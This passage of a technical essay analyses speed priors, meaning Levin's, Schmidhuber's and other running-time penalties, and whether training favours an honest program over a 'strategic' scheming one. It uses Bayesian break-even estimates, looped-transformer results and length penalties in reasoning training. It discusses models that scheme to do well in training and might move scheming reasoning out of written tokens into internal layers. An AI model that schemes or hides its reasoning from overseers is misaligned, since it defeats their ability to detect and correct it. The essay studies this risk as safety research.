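This invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the prior predicts badly. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is false for Schmidhuber's prior but leave the question open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also reports no such result for this prior on random data.

The exchange rate doesn't cause the trouble, because the proof works for a prior with the same rate as Schmidhuber's. This prior has weights $2^{-|p|}/\sqrt{t}$ and ranks all programs in the same order as his. Under both, a program that is fifty bits shorter can run $2^{100}$ times as long and keep the same weight. The proof works for this prior because its length coefficient is 1. It requires each extra bit of program to halve the weight, but it doesn't fix how many doublings of running time have the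 same effect.

### A price per step stops the learning

A linear penalty has the right length coefficient but fails for a different reason. Its weight is $2^{-|p| - \lambda t}$, and running time grows with the data. Suppose a pattern saves one bit per symbol compared with storing the data, and working it out takes $s$ steps per symbol. Over $n$ symbols, the pattern saves $n$ bits and costs $\lambda s n$. It is worth using only if

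$$s < \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

and $n$ has dropped out, so more data can't help.

Take a sequence that looks like coin tosses but follows a hidden rule, which takes 500 bits to write down and 5,000 steps per symbol to apply. At $\lambda = 0.001$ bits per step, each symbol adds one bit to the total if it is stored and five bits if it is computed. After a million symbols, the total for storage is still about 4 million bits lower. A predictor that chooses the lower total therefore stores the symbols, which don't help it predict the next one, and it is wrong half the time. At Levin's rate, being 5,000 times slower adds a fixed 12.3 bits to the rule's 500, so the rule has the lower total after 513 symbols.

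Filan and colleagues give the general condition that the prior may fall short of $\mu$ by a factor that grows with $n$, as long as the factor grows more slowly than an exponential. They illustrate this with the prior that treats all data as coin tosses, which never learns anything even though it is within a factor of $2^n$ of every distribution.

For the guarantee to cover all polynomial-time data, a penalty that depends only on running time must therefore grow more slowly than any power of $t$. A penalty of $\sqrt{t}$ bits is already too large for data that take $n^2$ steps. The logarithm meets this condition, but so does its square, $(\log_2 t)^2$, which gives a relative entropy of $O(\log^2 n)$, still far below $n$. With the squared logarithm, doubling the running time adds about 28 bits to the penalty for a program that takes 10,000 steps and 81 bits for one that takes a trillion.

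| Weight of a program | Proved limit on $D_n$ for polynomial-time data | Slowdown that 50 bits buy a rival of a 9,990-step program |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-\lvert p\rvert}$ | Constant | Any |
| $2^{-\lvert p\rvert}/t$ (Levin's rate) | $O(\log n)$ | $2^{50}$ |
| $2^{-\lvert p\rvert}/t^{b}$ | $O(\log n)$, multiplied by $b$ | $2^{50/b}$ |
| $2^{-2\lvert p\rvert}/t$ (Schmidhuber) | $O(\log n)$ without randomness, up to linear with it | $2^{100}$ |
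| $2^{-\lvert p\rvert - (\log_2 t)^2}$ | $O(\log^2 n)$ | 3.4 |
| $2^{-\lvert p\rvert - \lambda t}$ | None that grows more slowly than $n$ | $50/\lambda$ extra steps |

Thus, for the same reduction in program length, one rule can allow a 3.4-fold slowdown and another a quadrillion-fold slowdown, even though both have useful guarantees on the same class of data. Both rules select the strategic program, which is only 0.1% slower.

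### Defences of Levin's value

The strongest argument for a coefficient of exactly 1 is that a program's Kt value is then roughly the logarithm of the work a blind search needs to find it. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* states the underlying principle that no program gets more running time than its probability times the total search time.

With another coefficient, the score would no longer determine how long Levin's search takes, as the search for primes illustrates. A fast method of constructing primes implies that some primes have low Kt, and Lu and Oliveira note that the converse also holds. If some prime of each length $n$ has a Kt of $m$, Levin's search finds a prime of that length in roughly $2^m$ steps. For 1,000-bit primes, a Kt of 100 would mean about $2^{100}$ steps. With $\alpha = 2$, a score of 100 could belong to a 100-bit program that finishes at once,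 which the search would need about $2^{100}$ steps to find, or to a very short program that runs for $2^{50}$ steps, which it would find in about $2^{50}$.

This defence also answers the objection about machines, because the steps to count are those of the machine that does the search. But it assumes that the search is blind. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter describes an algorithm that divides its time between running programs and looking for proofs that they are correct and fast. It matches the fastest provably correct program to within a factor of 5, plus lower-order terms. Finding the program adds to those lower-order terms instead of multiplying the running time by $2^{|p|}$. On large enough problems, then, fifty extra bits of program make almost no difference to the total time, which depends almost entirely on how fast the program runs.

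Brute force may also be a poor model of how anyone builds an intelligent program. *exorcizing the speed prior* says that without a better method, advanced AI would probably be a very long way off, and that it is more likely that the model is wrong.

A separate defence of $S_{Kt}$ is that it needs no time limit fixed in advance. In *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, Vovk (1989) studied prediction when the mechanism behind the data is simple. As Filan and colleagues describe it, the user first chooses one function to limit how many bits of program the mechanism may read and another to limit its running time. If the first is logarithmic and the second polynomial, a single polynomial-time predictor works for every mechanism within the limits. But a user who allows $n^2$ steps has no guarantee for a mechanism that needs $n^5$, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial at once.

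That generality makes $S_{Kt}$ slower to compute than Vovk's predictor, which runs in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}$ provably can't. If it did, a polynomial-time program could generate the sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which $S_{Kt}$ assigns the lower probability. The theorem would then limit $S_{Kt}$ to $O(\log n)$ errors on this sequence, but $S_{Kt}$ gets every symbol wrong. The best method that Filan and colleagues found for computing $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time.

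Avoiding a time limit is a good reason to penalize the logarithm of running time, but it isn't a reason to prefer Levin's coefficient, because a prior with $b = 2$ doesn't need a limit either.

### One over t

Together, the loss bound and Schmidhuber's assumption come closer to singling out Levin's rate. The weights have a finite sum if $a$ is at least 1, and the proof of the bound fails on random data if $a$ is more than 1, which leaves $a = 1$. Schmidhuber assumes that data needing more than $t$ steps should have a total probability proportional to $1/t$. With $a = 1$, the upper limit on that total is $1/t^b$, which matches his assumption when $b = 1$.

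The argument then depends on the reasons for choosing $1/t$. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes by the fastest method. An observer inside one of these universes should expect that the longer a computation takes, the less likely the programmer is to run it. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he appeals to ordinary experience with computers, where most data take microseconds to generate, some take seconds or hours, and very few take days.

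Both reasons support a probability that falls as computing time $t$ rises, but neither supports $1/t$ over other rates. Data that take more than a day to compute are 86,400 times rarer than data that take more than a second under $1/t$, 294 times rarer under $1/\sqrt{t}$, and about 7.5 billion times rarer under $1/t^2$. All three rates are consistent with "very few". Schmidhuber calls polynomial time limits "somewhat arbitrary", and the same objection applies to the exponent in his own assumption.

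### What accuracy is worth

In the comments on cousin_it (2018), *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, Charlie Steiner suggested treating Solomonoff's prior as the real answer and a speed prior as a convenience for when computing time matters. Estimates of how much accurate prediction helps and how much computing time hurts might then give a principled exchange rate. Steiner tried for a few minutes to derive one but failed, because worst-case reasoning got stuck on very rare cases and it wasn't clear how to average over the rest. cousin_it thought length plus log time seemed all right but didn't know whether it was the best choice.

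In the simplest case, a user values each bit of avoided prediction loss at $v$ and pays $c$ for each step. A step is then worth $c/v$ bits, which gives a linear penalty with $\lambda = c/v$ instead of Levin's logarithmic one. If a bit is worth one cent and a cent buys a trillion steps, $\lambda$ is $10^{-12}$. The predictor will not use any pattern that takes more than a trillion steps per bit saved, which is reasonable here because the extra accuracy would cost more than it was worth. A logarithmic penalty would suit a user who paid the same for every doubling of running time, so that going from one trillion steps to two cost no more than going from one step to two.

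This approach determines which program to run, which may not be the more probable one. If the honest and strategic programs give the same answers to everything the user will ask, they are equally accurate. Any positive penalty on running time then favours the honest one, which is faster, however much shorter the strategic one is. The same penalty favours a lookup table over both, if the table covers all the questions.

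### Mixing distributions instead of programs

Filan and colleagues end by proposing a generalisation of $S_{Kt}$ that averages over probability distributions instead of programs that print the data, and discounts each distribution by the time it takes to compute. They expect the same kind of proof to give loss bounds when the distributions can be computed in polynomial time, but it is unknown how hard the new prior itself would be to compute.

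Such a mixture would allow other values of $a$, the one coefficient that the original proof fixes. A program that prints coin tosses has to contain them, which is why doubling the coefficient on length did so much damage. A distribution only has to describe the coin. If that description takes 100 bits, doubling the coefficient adds 100 bits to the limit on relative entropy, however many tosses follow. The logarithmic bound would then hold for any fixed $a$ of at least 1, as well as for any fixed $b$.

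## The price of computation in real training

Theory leaves much of the exchange rate open. Training a standard neural network seems unlikely to impose one in practice, because the network takes the same number of steps on every input, whatever its parameters are.

### A circuit of fixed size and speed

Counting arguments infer that scheming is likely from the large number of goals that would lead to it. Critics object that gradient descent doesn't search through programs of different lengths and speeds. It adjusts the parameters of a single circuit whose size, structure and running time the developers have already fixed. The critics conclude that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors based on circuit size are irrelevant to neural networks.

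*Musings on the Speed Prior* draws on double descent, a pattern in which larger networks first do better on new data, then worse around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then better again. If larger networks count as slower, the fastest network that fits the data is the one that does worst on new data. A commenter raised an early form of the objection, replying that these experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed.

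Taken literally, the objection removes running time from Levin's measure. If every setting of the parameters takes 10,000 steps, every program's score includes the same 13.3 bits for time, and only length affects the ranking. Finishing early doesn't improve the score of an honest program that needs 9,990 of the steps.

Defenders of the counting arguments answered that they could easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size. The critics doubted this and asked for an example. One defender also conceded that Kolmogorov complexity gives clearly wrong answers about some aspects of neural networks. The same person had once hoped that a prior based on circuit size might rule out deception, but no longer thought so.

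*Proof idea* sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded length, running time and memory. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks. The bound also covers data unlike the training data.

Short programs can have an advantage even when every network is the same size. If an algorithm needs only some of the parameters, the rest are padding that can take many values without changing the output, so more parameter settings implement it. Solomonoff's weights came from the same kind of padding. But this reply includes running time only as a hard limit, so it supports a preference for short programs without giving a reason to prefer faster ones among those that fit in the network.

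### Running time paid for in loss

Even when a network has a fixed number of steps, how it uses them can affect its predictions. If a strategic program uses ten of its 10,000 steps to reason about training, it has 9,990 left for the task. If those ten steps would have improved its predictions, its loss, the average prediction penalty in bits per training token, is slightly higher than that of an otherwise identical program that spends all 10,000 steps on the task. The two programs then behave differently, and their losses on the training data distinguish them.

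In an idealised Bayesian learner, the strategic program starts with an advantage of $k$ bits and loses $\Delta L$ bits on each of $n$ tokens:

$$\log_2(\text{posterior odds}) = k - n\,\Delta L$$

With $k = 50$ and $n = 10^{13}$, the odds become even when

$$\Delta L = \frac{50}{10^{13}} = 5 \times 10^{-12} \text{ bits per token}$$

This amounts to lowering the probability of every correct token by about 3.5 parts in a trillion. Ten trillion tokens is a realistic amount of training data. The language models that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses for comparison were trained on 2 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Over that range, the break-even loss falls from $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ bits.

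How much would ten steps actually add to the loss? A rough answer comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a network's size and the amount of training data. For conventional networks, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a law in which the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters $N$ is $58\,N^{-0.251}$, in natural units. Differentiating this for a billion-parameter network gives

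$$0.251 \times 58 \times (10^{9})^{-0.251} \approx 0.080 \text{ nats} \approx 0.116 \text{ bits}$$

for each unit of proportional change in $N$. Suppose that losing 0.1% of the steps does as much harm as losing 0.1% of the parameters, as it might if the network lost one layer in a thousand. The loss then rises by about 0.00012 bits per token, or 1.2 billion bits over the whole of training. The strategic program's 50 bits would cover this only if the displaced steps were 23 million times less useful than average.

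The time coefficient is then $\alpha \approx 800$ billion, close to the 700 billion that Carlsmith's percentages implied for a trillion-bit program. Extending the same curve to a trillion parameters, far beyond the data it was fitted to, still gives a penalty of about 200 million bits for the ten steps.

The strategic program could also lower its loss by using its saved parameters for the task. By the same formula, a billion-parameter network gains about 1,200 bits over training for each extra parameter it can use. With fifty extra parameters it gains about 58,000 bits, which is much more than 50 but far less than 1.2 billion. In this idealisation, the outcome depends on the share of useful capacity that each program leaves for the task.

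The argument's weak point is its assumption that the displaced steps were useful. Consistent with Carlsmith's caveat about parallel processing, a network might reason about training in a few spare units while the rest of each layer works on the task. If those units would otherwise have done nothing, the loss doesn't rise and the strategic program keeps its 50-bit advantage.

Differences in skill could matter as much as differences in time. Carlsmith imagines two people stacking bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and the other out of a passion for it. He would bet on the second, who has tastes and habits suited to the work. He calls the argument speculative for AI and gives it little weight, but a Bayesian learner with $10^{13}$ tokens would respond to a performance gap far too small for anyone to notice.

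### Where gradient descent departs from the ideal

The Bayesian learner compares complete programs and adds up the evidence between them over the whole of training, but gradient descent keeps no such total. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes training with batches of up to 8 million tokens. At $5 \times 10^{-12}$ bits per token, a batch of that size provides 0.00004 bits of evidence against the strategic program, so reaching 50 bits takes 1.25 million batches.

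Gradient descent can act on that evidence only if small changes to the weights lead from the strategic program towards the honest one and lower the loss along the way. If every nearby change makes predictions worse, the network can stay strategic even though an honest network with lower loss exists. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* doubts the Bayesian account of deep learning for a related reason, that local learning is usually a completely different algorithm. *Proof idea* treats gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes less computation, in which training steps tend to make simple updates.

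Carlsmith describes one path that local changes might follow. Once a strategic model has stored the conclusion "do well in training" and that conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might fix the conclusion in place and remove the goals that first led to it. The result would be much closer to an honest program, and no step would require comparing two finished programs.

The number of tokens that count may also be much smaller than $10^{13}$, because a model can't scheme before it understands that it is in training. If that understanding and a suitable goal appear only in the last billion tokens, the break-even loss rises ten-thousandfold, to $5 \times 10^{-8}$ bits per token. That is still small, but when a program appears this late, most of the training that could have removed it is already over.

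### Running the same layers again

Experiments on looped transformers measure more directly how far extra computation can replace stored parameters. These networks run one block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes one group of these studies as measuring an "exchange rate" among repeated passes, distinct layers and training compute.

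Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 networks in which each input passed through the equivalent of 20 layers. Some had 20 distinct layers, while others ran a smaller block two, four or eight times. They found that running a block $r$ times is only as good as having about $r^{0.46}$ distinct blocks, so four passes are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. Within the looped block, 1% more passes has about the same effect as 0.46% more parameters. This gives some support to Carlsmith's comparison of percentages, at least for average loss and a small number of passes.

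In one example, a looped network with 410 million parameters and four passes performs about as well as a conventional one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as a conventional one with a billion. At two bits per parameter, the looped network is 340 million bits shorter than the 580-million-parameter one. It takes about 1.7 times as many steps, which adds 0.8 bits at Levin's rate. The looped network therefore does much better on Levin's measure, but a developer with a fixed amount of training computation would get a lower loss from a conventional network.

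The measured rate depends on how the network is designed and trained. When Schwethelm and colleagues used a common shortcut that trains only on the later passes, the exponent fell to 0.38. Adding parallel channels between passes raised it to 0.65. Both changes lowered the loss.

The benefit of extra passes also seems to level off. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted three formulas to networks with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at 16. A formula in which the benefit approaches a ceiling had an average error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a power law like the one above and 0.257 for a straight line. If the ceiling is real, extra passes can replace only a limited number of parameters. Levin's measure has no such ceiling, because another doubling of running time always offsets another bit of program length.

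Memory and reasoning differ greatly in ways that average loss doesn't show. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* trained small networks to memorise invented biographies, with birth dates, universities and employers. The networks stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a different estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, and reports that the two-bit figure falls to one bit when a network is trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

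The same researchers then tested networks on nested arithmetic problems, which require a few stored rules and many steps. The results for problems with up to 24 operations were very different.

| Network | Distinct layers | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Small, looped | 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| Medium, looped | 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| Conventional | 12 | 1 | 34.8% |

The last three networks all perform twelve layers of computation. The two looped ones do better than the third with at most a quarter as many distinct layers, perhaps because the task applies the same rules repeatedly.

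Larger models show a similar split. Chen and colleagues compared a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to a conventional model with 2.9 billion, both trained with the same amount of compute. With four passes, the looped model scored 41.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 42.9% for the conventional model, and 31.5% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 29.8%. On trivia questions it scored only 27.1%, compared with 39.8%, although it used 1.5 times as much computation per token.

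In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each layer of a 200-million-parameter network learn how often to repeat. Looping reduced the loss on mathematics by 22%, and the looped network beat one with three times as many layers, though the deeper network did better on commonsense questions. The early layers made little use of extra passes even though the training objective did not penalize them, so a network may have no use for more computation even without a penalty.

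The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and conventional networks on mathematical word problems or basic reasoning tasks, and they left the question open. Their models were small, and they suggest that training data with more reasoning might reveal a difference.

For the strategic program, the split suggests that a network can recompute a fact only if it already stores something to compute it from. Levin's measure treats blind search as roughly equal to storage, but looping can't give a network an arbitrary birth date that it never stored. It may be easier for a capable model to work out what training rewards, because it already stores a lot of information about its developers and its task. The experiments didn't test goals or deception, so they don't show how many parameters such an inference would save.

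### A price on written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can write 500 tokens for one question and 20,000 for another, so the fixed-circuit objection doesn't apply to their total running time. Developers often penalize that time directly by adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to each question, the penalty lowers the reward of long ones, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

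The simplest length penalty cuts the answer off at a set limit. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, used this method to shorten outputs by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. It attributes the loss of accuracy in previous attempts to poor optimisation rather than to the crudeness of the penalty. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant, ThinkPrune, that lowers the limit as training goes on.

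Other methods vary the penalty per token. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys several, including one that penalises an answer only if it exceeds the budget for an easy question and another that rewards the model for leaving part of its budget unused. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty per token that rises with the number of the model's sampled answers that are correct, so it is higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

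Penalising every token equally can also reduce accuracy, because some tokens contribute more than others. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) therefore penalises only the tokens it rates as unimportant. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among reasoning steps according to how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer.

Suppose a strategic model writes 20 extra tokens of reasoning about why it should cooperate. Each form of penalty treats them differently.

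| Penalty | Charge for the 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Cut-off at a limit | None, unless they push the answer past the limit |
| Fixed price per token | The same on every question |
| Charge above a budget | None while the answer stays within budget |
| Higher price on easy questions | High on easy questions, low on hard ones |
| Charge for unimportant tokens | The full price, if the method rates them as unimportant |

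An adaptive penalty is weakest on hard questions, where it leaves the most room for strategic reasoning, while a penalty on the maximum running time leaves room for it on easy questions.

Raising the coefficient can fail to increase the pressure to use fewer tokens. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that training responds only to differences in reward among answers to the same question. If every sampled answer contains the same 20 tokens of scheming, a fixed penalty on those tokens lowers all the rewards equally and creates no pressure to remove them. That pressure appears only when some of the answers leave them out.

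A common training method, GRPO, also divides these differences by their standard deviation. If all the answers are correct and the reward is $1 - \lambda \ell$ for an answer of $\ell$ tokens, the signal that each answer receives is

$$\frac{(1 - \lambda \ell) - (1 - \lambda \bar{\ell})}{\lambda \sigma} = -\frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the lengths. The price $\lambda$ has cancelled. If lengths typically vary by 500 tokens, dropping 20 improves the signal by 0.04 standard deviations. Doubling $\lambda$ changes nothing until some answers are wrong, when it affects how length weighs against correctness.

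That comparison with correctness limits how heavily developers can penalize computation. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* warns that under the usual subtractive penalty, too large a coefficient can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, the same as for a wrong one. The paper's own penalty shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the same rule can affect models very differently.

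These papers measure length and accuracy, but none reports a test of whether a penalty changes deceptive or reward-seeking reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposed a test that would address this, which starts with a model that has a visible habit of scheming and trains it under a mild length penalty. A fall in visible scheming would still be ambiguous, because the model might have moved the reasoning into its internal layers, where a penalty on written tokens doesn't apply.

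### Comparing models with an exact prior

The benchmark by Ozelim and Zenil compares finished language models with an exact Bayesian predictor based on 86 million short programs. They tested models of up to 675 billion parameters in 105 configurations, first on inferring a hidden program from examples and then on predicting a program's output one symbol at a time.

Their score is 1 for a perfect match with the exact predictor, 0 for the worst possible predictions, and 0.5 for a baseline that gives equal probability to "0", "1" and "end" at every step. Models answered up to 92% of questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 whose probabilities were available scored below the baseline. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their predictions weren't detectably closer to the exact probabilities. Ozelim and Zenil conclude that the models' predictions are more like those of a machine without loops,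 or of simple statistics on recent symbols, than those of a machine with loops.

The models also lost correct answers as they saw more examples. They lost about one for every two they gained, while the exact predictor lost one for every nine and always recovered. About a quarter of the tasks that a model solved at some point ended with a wrong answer after eight examples. A Bayesian predictor can abandon a correct answer while a rival hypothesis is still plausible, so a single reversal proves little, but the frequency suggests that the models don't update steadily from any fixed prior.

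The mismatch provides almost no evidence about how heavily the models penalize running time. In the first task, the weights used to score the models penalize both program length and running time, while those in an extended version of the benchmark penalize length alone. Removing the time penalty changed the exact predictions by an average of only 0.027 bits on a scale from 0 to 1 and hardly changed the ranking of the models. A model that used Levin's exchange rate and one that ignored time would therefore look nearly the same on this task.

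The prompts mention a fixed program but not the machine or the prior, so a model could reason well from different assumptions and still score badly. The tasks are also curated. In the second task, the exact predictor did worse than the baseline on the actual symbols, with a loss of 2.65 bits per symbol against 1.59. Much of the disagreement in that task was about when the output would end. Without that part, 69 of 80 runs still fell below the baseline, but the gap was about a third of its original size.

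The benchmark also measures finished models' predictions about short programs in a prompt, which needn't match the biases of the training process that produced their weights. Because it scores only predictions, it can't distinguish an honest program from a strategic one that makes the same predictions.
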